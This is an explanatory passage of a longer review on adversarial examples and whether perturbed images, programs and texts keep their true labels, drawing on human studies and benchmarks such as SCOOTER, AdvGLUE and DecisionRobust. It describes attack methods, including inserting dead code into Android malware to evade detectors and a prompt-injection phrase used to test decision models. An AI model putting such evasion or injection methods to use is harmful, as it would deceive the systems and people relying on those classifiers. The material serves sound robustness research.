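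The researchers recruited 119 people online. In each trial, participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, with no disruptive pattern afterwards. They then had unlimited time to choose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers also measured how often each person pressed a button at random when shown simple shapes, and corrected the results for this.

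At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations generated with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With those generated using the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When these perturbations targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine categories.

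The 60% figure is more informative than the 90%. If an attack only made a photograph unrecognisable, people would guess, and eight out of nine guesses (89%) would miss the original category, which is nearly the same as the reported 90%. Guessing can't explain why 60% of answers named the attack's target category.

The size of the perturbation can't explain the result either. The researchers estimated from earlier tests that people still recognise objects in photographs covered by random noise of ℓ2 size up to 30. When they moved each photograph as far towards a real picture of the target category as the budget allowed, people still chose the target at the baseline rate. The effect changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a glimpse as short as the one in the 2018 experiment.

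People are less robust to small perturbations than they looked in earlier studies. Researchers had taken people's resistance to random noise and to attacks made with ordinary networks as evidence that human answers are stable against any small perturbation, but ordinary networks produce only weak attacks on human vision. Gaziv and colleagues noted that their own figures are also lower bounds, because changes made using a network that resembled human vision more closely might be even more effective.

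Perturbations made with the network trained at a budget of 3 affected people most. Those made with the network trained at 1 had less effect, and those made with the network trained at 10 had to be slightly larger for the same effect. The same amount of disruption typically took about twice the perturbation in people as in a second network given the same training at a budget of 3.

The attack also worked from other starting images. People chose the target category 51% of the time when it started from photographs of these animals from a different source, 55% when it started from assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from pure noise. The last two figures are weaker evidence about the true label, because an arbitrary photograph may show none of the nine animals, noise certainly doesn't, and participants couldn't answer "none of these". The researchers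 noted that the results from noise were often unconvincing for some categories, even though people selected the intended button.

The averages also don't show how many photographs acquired a new label. Targeted answers of 60% could mean that everyone saw the new category in 60% of the images, or that opinion was split on most of them. Each image had answers from at least two people, which is too few to establish a majority for every image. The exact number matters less for the assumption f(x) = f(x + β(x)), because the assumption fails at this budget for any photograph where the new category was the most common answer, even if these were only a modest share of the total.

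### How a budget of 30 compares with benchmark budgets

An ℓ2 budget of 30 is ten times the usual training budget of 3 for photographs of this size, 224 pixels square. Each photograph has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of ℓ2 size 30 spread evenly over all of them would change each value by 30/√150,528, or about 20/255. The table converts other sizes to the same scale.

| ℓ2 size | Change per value if spread evenly | Where the size comes from |
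|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/255 | Usual ℓ2 training budget |
| 6.1 | 4/255 | Largest change within the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet |
| 9 | 6/255 | Over 10% of people's answers name the chosen target |
| 12.2 | 8/255 | Largest change within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
| 30 | 20/255 | About 90% of answers leave the original category; 60% name the target |
| 130 | 85/255 | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

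The experiment shows that a change much smaller than the distance between two ordinary photographs can alter what people report. This doesn't establish that the labels on ImageNet benchmarks are wrong, because the main result used a perturbation about five times as large as an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows, and ten times the usual ℓ2 budget.

The smaller effect at an ℓ2 size of 9 is more relevant to budgets in use, since 9 is less than the 12.2 that a budget of 8/255 permits. But an ℓ2 limit, unlike an ℓ∞ limit, lets an attack concentrate its changes on a few important edges. The researchers inspected images made with an ℓ∞ limit and thought the effects looked comparable, but they also found that networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget were much less effective guides. The attacked CIFAR-10 photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues could no longer recognise are more direct evidence about 8/255 itself,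 though the images are far smaller and only three people judged them.

Gaziv and colleagues did not test whether people could detect the changes, and many were probably visible. In the face study, people picked out the altered photograph 88% of the time at 16/255, which is smaller than the average change Gaziv and colleagues used. The participants who called a dog a crab had never seen the original dog, so they had nothing to compare the picture with. The result shows that a change with a small norm can alter the label people give. It doesn't test the other part of the usual defence, that a change nobody can see doesn't affect the label.

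### Whether a robust network can stand in for people

If adversarially trained networks can find changes that alter people's answers, a researcher might use such a network, instead of asking people, to determine when the true label has changed. Some later findings seem to support this approach. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* found that perturbations designed with adversarially trained brain models, unlike those from standard models, follow directions that the brain responds to. Experiments on monkeys, including work from 2025 and 2026, have also used adversarially trained networks to design images that control the activity of visual brain areas.

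*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether these networks draw category borders where people do. The study used four networks with high robust accuracy on ImageNet, all trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each pair of networks, a program searched for images that the two networks confidently placed in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The program adjusted the inputs to an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the images contained object-like shapes. Sixty people then judged 1,008 of these images, with ten people choosing between the two classes for each image.

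People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, compared with 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% for the four networks.

The average of these four figures had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers. Whenever one agreed with a person, the other disagreed. The individual figures could still have differed widely, but no network stood out from the rest. If one of them had drawn its borders as people do, it would have agreed with them most of the time. The researchers simulated viewers whose answers followed each network's probabilities in turn, and that network agreed with its simulated viewers 86% to 88% of the time. Even on images where all ten real people gave the same answer, each network agreed with them between 45% and 55% of the time.

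Another 17 robust networks had no role in making the images, so comparing them with people avoids the forced average. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images may still have been unusually hard for these networks, because they came from a search for places where similar networks went wrong. But among the 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people.

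The images did not have to be close to any photograph, so the experiment doesn't measure how often labels change within a benchmark budget. A robust network could help measure that, however. Reznik and colleagues explained that a perturbation can affect both networks and people if they share some sensitivities, even when their category boundaries differ in many other places. A robust network can therefore propose images whose labels may have changed, as one did for Gaziv and colleagues, but people still have to say what those images show.

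## Visible changes that leave the true label alone

A visible change can leave the true label unchanged. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, so the assumption f(x) = f(x + β(x)) does not require the perturbation to be imperceptible. Researchers who study visible changes need a way other than imperceptibility to establish that the true label has stayed the same.

### Stickers on road signs

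*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes an attack that used only black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen wrong label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. A black sticker on a white letter changes the pixels by nearly the whole brightness range, so its ℓ∞ size is close to 1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 1 allows every possible image.

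*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that people who inspect a traffic sign with adversarial stickers on it can see the changes, and that such stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time. The paper's own attack leaves the object alone and puts a dotted sticker on the camera. If the true label f(x) is the sign's legal meaning, nothing on the camera can change it, but if f(x) is whatever people see in the picture, a camera sticker could change it by hiding enough of the sign. Researchers have to choose between these definitions before they can check whether a visible change preserves the label.

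### Small rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. The largest shift was 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and 24 pixels for the larger ImageNet photographs. The most thorough attack tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions on each image. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks.

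| Collection | Unaltered | One random combination | Worst of ten random combinations | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget gave little or no protection. A digit classifier trained that way fell to 1.2% accuracy, lower than the ordinary network's, and a CIFAR-10 classifier fell to 6.0%.

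These drops reflect errors only if the images still show what they showed before. A shift could push the detail that identifies an object out of the frame. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues added black borders to the photographs so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on them. Accuracy still fell from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet.

The narrow limits were meant to keep the images visually similar. Relying on them is reasonable for animals and vehicles, whose labels don't change when the camera tilts, but it would be wrong for a task where the answer depends on orientation. For example, a clock face without numerals that shows 3:00 reads about 4:05 after a 30-degree clockwise turn.

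### How large a one-pixel shift can be

Gilmer and colleagues observed that, for most images, a sideways shift of one pixel is large in every norm. For example, suppose a 32×32 colour image consists of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black and white. Moving the pattern one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 values change by 1, so the ℓ∞ size of the change is 1 and the ℓ2 size is √3,072, or about 55.4.

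The two striped images are as far apart as any two images of their dimensions can be, yet anyone would describe both as "stripes". The ℓ2 distance between them is about 32 times the largest that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. For a photograph 224 pixels square, the same calculation gives an ℓ2 distance of 388, about three times the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

Wider stripes reduce the ℓ2 size, because only the pixels next to an edge change. With stripes w pixels wide, one column in every w changes, and the size is √(3,072/w). Stripes eight pixels wide give 19.6. A single top-to-bottom edge between black and white gives 9.8, more than five times the 1.74 that the usual budget allows. The ℓ∞ size is 1 in all these cases. A one-pixel shift of any photograph stays within 8/255 only if no two side-by-side pixels differ by more than eight brightness levels, and almost any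 visible outline breaks that condition.

As with the digits, a larger budget can't solve the problem, because one that included the shifted stripes would include every image.

### Removing the norm bound

An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong, with no norm limiting how far it may be from a labelled original. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest in which defenders would submit models that label an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Attackers could submit any image, including one not made by altering an original.

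Without a bound on the perturbation, there is no longer a justification for copying the original label to the changed input. An attacker could replace a photograph of a bird with one of a bicycle, and the old label would then be wrong. The only sensible comparison is then the one used in the error-region risk, between the classifier's output h(x') and the true label f(x'), and someone has to supply f(x').

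Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which human judges would decide the true label. An attack would succeed only if all the judges agreed that the image was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle, and the model confidently gave the other answer. Because people had to look at every submission, the proposal limited each team to ten attacks a day. Defenders could appeal if they disagreed with the judges. Images did not have to look natural or unaltered, so a bird covered in stickers would have been a valid entry as long as all the judges still saw a bird.

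### The definition in SCOOTER

Most later unrestricted attacks alter existing photographs, for example by changing their colours, and researchers usually claim that people won't notice. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of attack and provides a procedure for testing the claim with viewers.

Their definition starts from P(y | x), the share of people who would give image x the label y. The original image must have exactly one correct label, and the model must get it right. An altered version x' is then an unrestricted adversarial example if the change does not come from an ℓp limit on the pixels and three conditions hold:

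1. The most common human label for x' is the same as for x.
2. The model's answer h(x') differs from that label.
3. On average, people rate x' as about equally likely to be a modified image as real images from the same source, within a tolerance Δ.

The first condition is the assumption f(x) = f(x'), where f is the most common answer. It doesn't depend on how common that answer is. If 95% of people call the original a lizard, but only 40% call the altered version a lizard and 35% call it a snake, the condition still holds. A model that answers "snake" for the altered version is therefore wrong by definition, even though about a third of viewers gave the same answer.

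Without the requirement of a single correct label, an attacker could claim success by leaving unchanged an image that the model already misclassified. With a photograph of both a cradle and a teddy bear, an attacker could also claim success by switching the model from one valid answer to the other. To meet the requirement, Fazlija and colleagues started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and used a published relabelling to keep the 39,394 that show exactly one ImageNet object. From these, they kept up to five images per class that the model classified correctly and with high confidence, then inspected them by hand for watermarks, filters and other existing edits. After replacing or cropping some, they had 2,966 images.

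The third condition makes this definition narrower than the one Brown and colleagues used. A stop sign with obvious stickers fails it, even if everybody still reads "stop". The condition also doesn't compare x' with the original. An attacker could replace the whole scene with a different photograph of the same kind of animal and still meet the condition, as long as the new photograph looked authentic.

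### What viewers said about six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online and ran a separate study for each of six attacks. Participants first took a colour blindness test, then had to pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. In the main part, each person rated 50 real images, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The images came up at random, so a participant did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. Of the 599 people invited, 346 provided usable ratings.

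Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours chosen regions, and Natural Color Fool recolours each part of the scene using colours typical of such scenes. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind many text-to-image systems. All six attacks targeted a network adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

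The study reports average ratings and does not give the share of images that people judged to be real. But the averages do set an upper limit on the share of ratings that were "probably real" or "definitely real". If that share is p, the average is at least 3p − 2, its value when all those ratings are +1 and all the rest are −2. So p can be at most (average + 2)/3, which is shown in the last column.

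| Attack | Images on which it fooled the network | Average rating, attacked | Average rating, real | Attacked images: most ratings that could be "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 31% |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 11% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 10% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 20% |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 49% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 28% |

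The researchers set the tolerance Δ at 0.2 rating points. They used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with a conventional significance test doesn't show that two groups are alike. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the ratings differ by more than 0.2, and the data did not rule this out for any attack. The smallest gap between real and attacked images, for AdvPP, was 1.11 points, more than five times the tolerance.

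The conditions favoured detection because participants knew they were looking for modifications, and half of the ordinary images had them. Fazlija and colleagues also suggested that the attacks may have had to make cruder changes than in the papers that introduced them because the network was adversarially trained. Neither point is likely to fully explain a gap this large for the colour attacks, where at most a third of ratings could have been "real".

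### Whether those images kept their labels

Participants were not asked what the images showed, so the study tested the third condition of the definition with people but not the first. It assumed that the attacked photographs had kept their labels. Asking for the class as well would have added a question per image to a study that already cost about £215 per attack.

There is some indirect evidence that visible changes can leave the true label alone. The researchers tested four ordinary networks on the attacked images. These networks had played no part in making the images and had classified about 99% of the originals correctly. On the images recoloured by Natural Color Fool, two of them still gave the original class more than 91% of the time, and the other two did so 85% and 66% of the time. The recolouring was the most conspicuous of the six attacks by average rating, but it evidently left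 plenty of information about the class in the picture. These images are probably the study's best examples of changes that are both visible and label-preserving.

The same four networks gave the original class for only 27% to 36% of the images from ACA. The attack may fool networks in general, or many of the images may no longer show the original object. Fazlija and colleagues described them as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, which fits the second explanation, but the networks' answers aren't enough to determine which is correct. If an image no longer shows the original object, the attack has not succeeded under the study's own definition, even if the image looks natural.

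Based on this study, a language model that accepts images cannot yet reliably replace the human raters. GPT-4o could rate every image for one attack for less than five dollars. But it gave the AdvPP images an average rating of +0.50, where people gave −0.52, and it flagged only 29% of them as modified. It also did not name the class.

### Testing the behaviour of a program

For computer programs, researchers can check part of the answer without asking anyone. Malware is software that does something harmful, so an altered version that still does the same harmful thing is still malware, whatever its code looks like. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what an attacker must specify when altering real objects such as programs, as opposed to the lists of numbers that a classifier computes from them. There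 are four constraints:

- the changes available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the meaning or behaviour that must stay the same;
- plausibility, or whether the result would look genuine to a person who inspected it;
- the automatic clean-up that the change must survive, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

This list separates whether a change preserves the label from whether anyone notices it. The paper applies the list to eleven attacks, and the entry for ordinary image classification shows how the two came to be confused. In that entry, a limit on an ℓp norm serves both to keep the image in its original class and to make the change imperceptible. The entries for programs treat the two separately. For example, one attack on PDF malware uses a sandbox, much like the virtual machine in Wang and colleagues' example, to confirm that the harmful network activity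 continues. It checks plausibility by confirming that an ordinary PDF reader can open the file.

Pierazzi and colleagues counted an altered program's behaviour as preserved if it did the same thing as the original in every test in a given set. They settled for this definition because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. One could use such a method to find out whether any program P ever finishes, by comparing a program that silently runs P and then prints "done" with a program that runs forever and prints nothing. The two behave alike only if P never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program finishes.

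A set of tests can therefore miss differences. A program that reads a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a thousand tests cover fewer than one in four million of them. The choice of tests also matters. If a malicious program does nothing until a certain date, the original and a broken copy will both do nothing in a sandbox before then, and the tests will pass even though the copy has lost its harmful function. Tests can also be too strict. An altered program that steals the same passwords but writes a different log file would fail a test that requires identical output, even though it is just as malicious.

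Another approach is to choose changes that cannot affect behaviour. In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of harmless apps into Android malware, behind conditions that are always false. The phone never runs the inserted code, so in principle the malware behaves as it did before, however much code the attacker adds. Editing mistakes could still break the app, so they installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They called this a smoke test and acknowledged that it could not explore every path through an app. It would catch an app that no longer starts, but would miss a failure that occurs only when the user opens a particular menu.

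An altered app that behaves exactly as before keeps its true label only if behaviour defines that label. The labels in this study came from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on a file. An app counted as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and the researchers discarded the apps in between. If they had applied the same rule to the altered apps, malware that no scanner flagged would have been relabelled harmless even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

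## Text: when a changed word changes the meaning

The label of a sentence usually depends on what readers take it to mean, so an altered sentence can't be tested the way an altered program can, by running it to see whether it still does the same thing. Readers can also see any ordinary edit, because even the smallest change to a word adds, removes or replaces a letter, whereas a pixel can become slightly lighter without anyone noticing. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that, for this reason, text has no clear equivalent of an indistinguishable change.

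The exception is a change that readers can't see. Computers store text as a sequence of codes. Some codes display nothing, and others display letters that look just like letters from another alphabet, so two texts can look identical to a reader but differ for a model. If readers' answers define the label, such a change doesn't affect it, as with an imperceptible change to a photograph. The label can still change if it depends on the codes themselves, as when the task is to check a password. For attacks that replace whole words, there must be some other reason to think the label stays the same.

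### Three one-word changes to a film review

Morris and colleagues show an attack on a negative one-line film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". The attack changed "film" to "films", and BERT, a language model trained here to tell positive reviews from negative ones, changed its classification from negative to positive. The table compares this edit with two invented ones.

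| Substitution | Words changed | Letters changed | Label of the new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "film" becomes "films" | 1 | 1 | Negative |
| "Skip" becomes "Rent" | 1 | 4 | Unclear |
| "Skip" becomes "See" | 1 | 3 | Positive |

A reviewer who says to rent the film and buy the soundtrack may like both, or may think the film isn't worth owning. "Positive" is the correct label for the review with "See" but not for the one with "films".

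Counting the changed words doesn't show which edits change the review's meaning, because the edit in every row changes one word out of ten. Counting letters doesn't show this either, because the edit that reverses the review changes fewer letters than the one that makes it unclear. A single letter can reverse a sentence, as when "now worth seeing" becomes "not worth seeing".

A budget of one word therefore allows all three edits. A model whose output stayed the same for every edit within that budget would label "See the film" negative, so the new review is an invariance example, like the redrawn digits. The argument from a chain of small steps also applies to text, because replacing one word at a time can turn any review into any other of the same length.

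### Similarity scores and grammar checks

Researchers have tried to exclude edits like "See" by measuring how similar words are in meaning. One method represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), so a minimum similarity of 0.5 allows words up to 1 apart, and a minimum of 0.9 allows words up to about 0.45 apart.

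Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, as "love" and "hate" do in sentences about films, so their vectors can be close together. Many attacks use vectors that have been adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart, but this only helps with opposites that the adjustment covers.

A sentence encoder converts a whole passage into one vector, so a program can compare a passage before and after an edit. Morris and colleagues cited two encoders whose similarity scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.87 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A high overall correlation doesn't rule out mistakes on pairs that differ by one decisive word. Grammar checkers are less relevant to the label, because an edit that changes the label can still produce a grammatical sentence, such as "See the film", and misspelling an insult doesn't stop it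 from being one.

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints on text attacks into four kinds: keeping the meaning, keeping the grammar, limiting the number of changed characters, and not arousing a reader's suspicion. They noted that an edit that keeps the meaning can still change the label. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may change the correct answer. Conversely, changing "a dull film about a boxer" to "a dull film about a jockey" changes the meaning but not the sentiment. Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the target function, f, which a general measure of meaning doesn't take into account.

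### How far attack success fell

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms and were said to preserve the text's meaning. The first, GeneticAttack, came from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. The second, TextFooler, followed in 2019.

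Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts that had fooled a model for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten people saw each text side by side with the original and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below 4 ("agree"). Earlier studies had often asked whether the texts were similar. Morris and colleagues thought this question overstated how well the attacks preserved meaning, because two passages can share nearly all their words and still mean different things.

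They then made TextFooler stricter. Based on people's ratings, they raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also rejected any edit that a grammar checker flagged as introducing an error. The table shows how often the attack then found a text that BERT misclassified.

| Dataset | Success, original TextFooler | Success, stricter version | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
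|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI (the same task, with more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

Removing the word threshold raised success on the single sentences the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

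Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's method had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

Some of the successful attacks lost under the stricter threshold had clearly changed the true label. In one review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy", so BERT's switch from positive to negative looks correct. But the fall of more than 70 percentage points in the success rate doesn't measure how often this happened, because people had rated the meaning of the whole text, not its sentiment, and a threshold strict enough to exclude bad substitutions will also exclude some good ones.

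### Whether readers still give the original label

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to label reviews of at most 50 words. The study used nine attacks that replace words, including TextFooler and FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative and said whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it.

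| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers thought a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |

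The two columns show that attacks that drew less suspicion did not always preserve the label better. Readers suspected BAE's texts less often than those of most other attacks, but gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. They suspected nearly two-thirds of the Kuleshov texts, but gave them the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews.

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack choose replacements by hiding a word and using a language model to predict what would fit the gap. Both "good" and "bad" fit the gap in "the film was …", so this method can easily reverse a review's meaning. BERTAttack preserves labels best of the three, perhaps partly because it can filter out opposites with a synonym dictionary.

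Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. That overestimates the attacks' effect, because readers also gave the "wrong" label to 11% of unaltered reviews. The attacks account for the difference of about 17 points. With only two possible labels, they could have produced that difference by reversing the meaning of about 22% of the reviews, or by making about 44% so unclear that readers guessed. A mixture of both is more likely, but the proportions can't be worked out from the totals.

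Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and the share of readers who gave the original label, so an edit count is a poor substitute for asking readers whether the label still fits. Texts with more changes did look more suspicious and less clear.

Readers rated how well TextFooler's texts preserved the original meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4, yet the texts kept their original label almost as often as unaltered reviews did. Most of TextFooler's successful attacks on such reviews therefore probably exposed real errors by the model, even when the new wording was poor. The 2018 claim about GeneticAttack also holds up in part, since readers usually classified FGA's texts correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) had been more critical of attacks in general, finding that their language was often unnatural and that they did not properly preserve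 the original label.

These findings are for short reviews with two possible labels. A review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so one bad substitution may not change the label, but the answer to a question about a date or a quantity may depend on a single word.

### AdvGLUE and its human filter

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked the labels of altered texts before using them to count models' errors. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five language tasks, including sentiment, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. For texts altered by word substitution or automatic rewriting, a program kept only those that several models misclassified. It also dropped texts with more than 15% of their words changed, or with a low similarity score if the attack had rewritten the whole sentence. Five trained annotators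 then labelled each remaining text, which entered the benchmark only if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.

About 10% of the generated texts passed both the automatic filters and human review. The paper's abstract says that around 90% changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support this. The filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them, often because the text failed to fool a second model. Of the texts that people read, about 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label.

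Even these shares include some failures that the attacks didn't cause. The annotators' majority answer also differed from the dataset's label on 5% to 15% of ordinary texts, depending on the task.

The filter also let at least one doubtful case through. A printed example began with two questions about learning martial arts, one at age 26 and the other at 24, which the dataset correctly marked as different. An automatic rewrite changed the 26 to 24. Both questions are now about the same age, but the correct answer in the benchmark is still "different", and "same" counts as an error.

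Models did badly on the texts that remained. DeBERTa, the best language model of that time, averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE and 92.7 on the unaltered benchmark, a gap too large for a few mistaken labels to explain.

### Edits that should change the answer

Other researchers make small edits to change the label. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people revise film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment. Models trained only on the original reviews did badly on the revised ones. Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, apply the same idea to test data. People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test items that typically change the correct answer, and they record the new answer.

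Unlike an ordinary attack, this kind of edit is meant to change the true label, so f(x) and f(x') differ and a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. The original label no longer applies, but the person who makes the edit knows its intended effect and can supply the new one.

Testing with both kinds of edit exposes a constant classifier like the one in the example on the line. If it labels every review negative, it passes when "film" becomes "films" but fails when "Skip" becomes "See".

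### How DecisionRobust checks its labels

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent benchmark that tests decision models, which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score instead of writing a reply. A company might use such a model to filter messages or pick a tool for a request. The benchmark requires an edited text to preserve both the correct decision and any meaning that matters to the task. Prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction such as "select the answer positive", may change the meaning, but the added text must not supply any real evidence about the answer.

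The researchers checked edited texts in stages:

1. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two general language models, answered each altered task without seeing the correct answer. Both had to give the original answer.
2. GPT-5 compared the original and edited requests. It rejected changes to facts, quantities, conditions or intent, even if the answer had stayed the same, but allowed spelling mistakes that a reader could correct.
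3. People made the final decision on every edited text.

The researchers had 10,093 altered inputs before the last two stages, including some with altered sensor readings. They describe 3,932 of these as label-checked, which implies that the other 6,161, or 61%, failed the first stage.

The check greatly reduced the measured success of the attacks. On Jev, the model the researchers used to construct the attacks, at least one attack caused an error on 69.7% of the inputs Jev had originally got right. That figure fell to 36.6% when the researchers counted only altered inputs that passed the check. On five other models, it fell from 39–52% to 12–23%. The drop was especially large on a test of how search systems handle negation, where Jev's figure fell from 98.0% to 20.4%.

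A text can fail the check even though its label hasn't changed, because the edit also misled one of the two checking models or the original question was too hard for it. The check then discards a real error by the model under test. It can also pass a text that has become unclear, since two models guessing independently between two answers would both give the original one a quarter of the time. The human review guards against this in the final set of 141 edited texts, but the percentages above don't reflect that review.

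All 30 models were less accurate on that final set. Jev fell from 97.9% to 27.0%, and a decision service from OpenAI fell from 91.4% to 77.9%. The researchers had favoured edits that fooled several models, so these figures aren't estimates of how often an arbitrary edit would succeed, but they do show that current models still make mistakes on texts whose labels human reviewers had confirmed. In one of these texts, a film review, an attack changed "god awful" to "god aiful". The meaning is still clear, but four of the six models used to select the edits switched from negative to positive.

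### When a task has many acceptable answers

Many language tasks have no single correct output. A sentence has several good translations, and a question may have many good replies. For such tasks, f(x) has to be a set of acceptable answers, and an output is an error only if it falls outside the set for the text the model received.

The usual shortcut then works only if the stored answer is still correct after the edit and every other answer is wrong. The second condition is false for most translations, even without an attack. Morris and colleagues mention attacks that try to change every word of a translation, but a translation can change completely and still be correct, so a changed output alone is not evidence of an error.

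The more detail a task requires, the more likely an edit is to change which answers are acceptable, and the less likely the stored answer is to remain one of them. Changing "film" to "films" in a review doesn't change its sentiment, but a French translation should now use the plural.

When a model has to give a score, Lan and colleagues accept any answer within 0.5 of the reference. If the reference is 3, a model's score can move from 2.6 to 3.4 after an edit and still count as correct, while a move from 3.4 to 3.6 counts as an error. This margin allows for small differences in judgement, but it stays centred on the original score. If the edit raises the score the text deserves to 4, a model that answers 4 is marked wrong.

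## Ambiguous inputs with no single correct label

A photograph, a scan or a sentence to be translated can have more than one defensible answer. The assumption f(x) = f(x + β(x)) requires the correct answer, f(x), to be settled before x is perturbed. If x is ambiguous, researchers first have to choose what f(x) stands for, and that choice can determine whether a perturbation has changed it.

### Three sources of ambiguity

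People sometimes disagree about what they see, as when one person takes a blurred animal for a cat and another takes it for a dog. f(x) could then be the most common label or the whole distribution of labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for the distribution. It treats the variation as a real difference in how people perceive images, and argues that training on one label per image forces a model to express false confidence.

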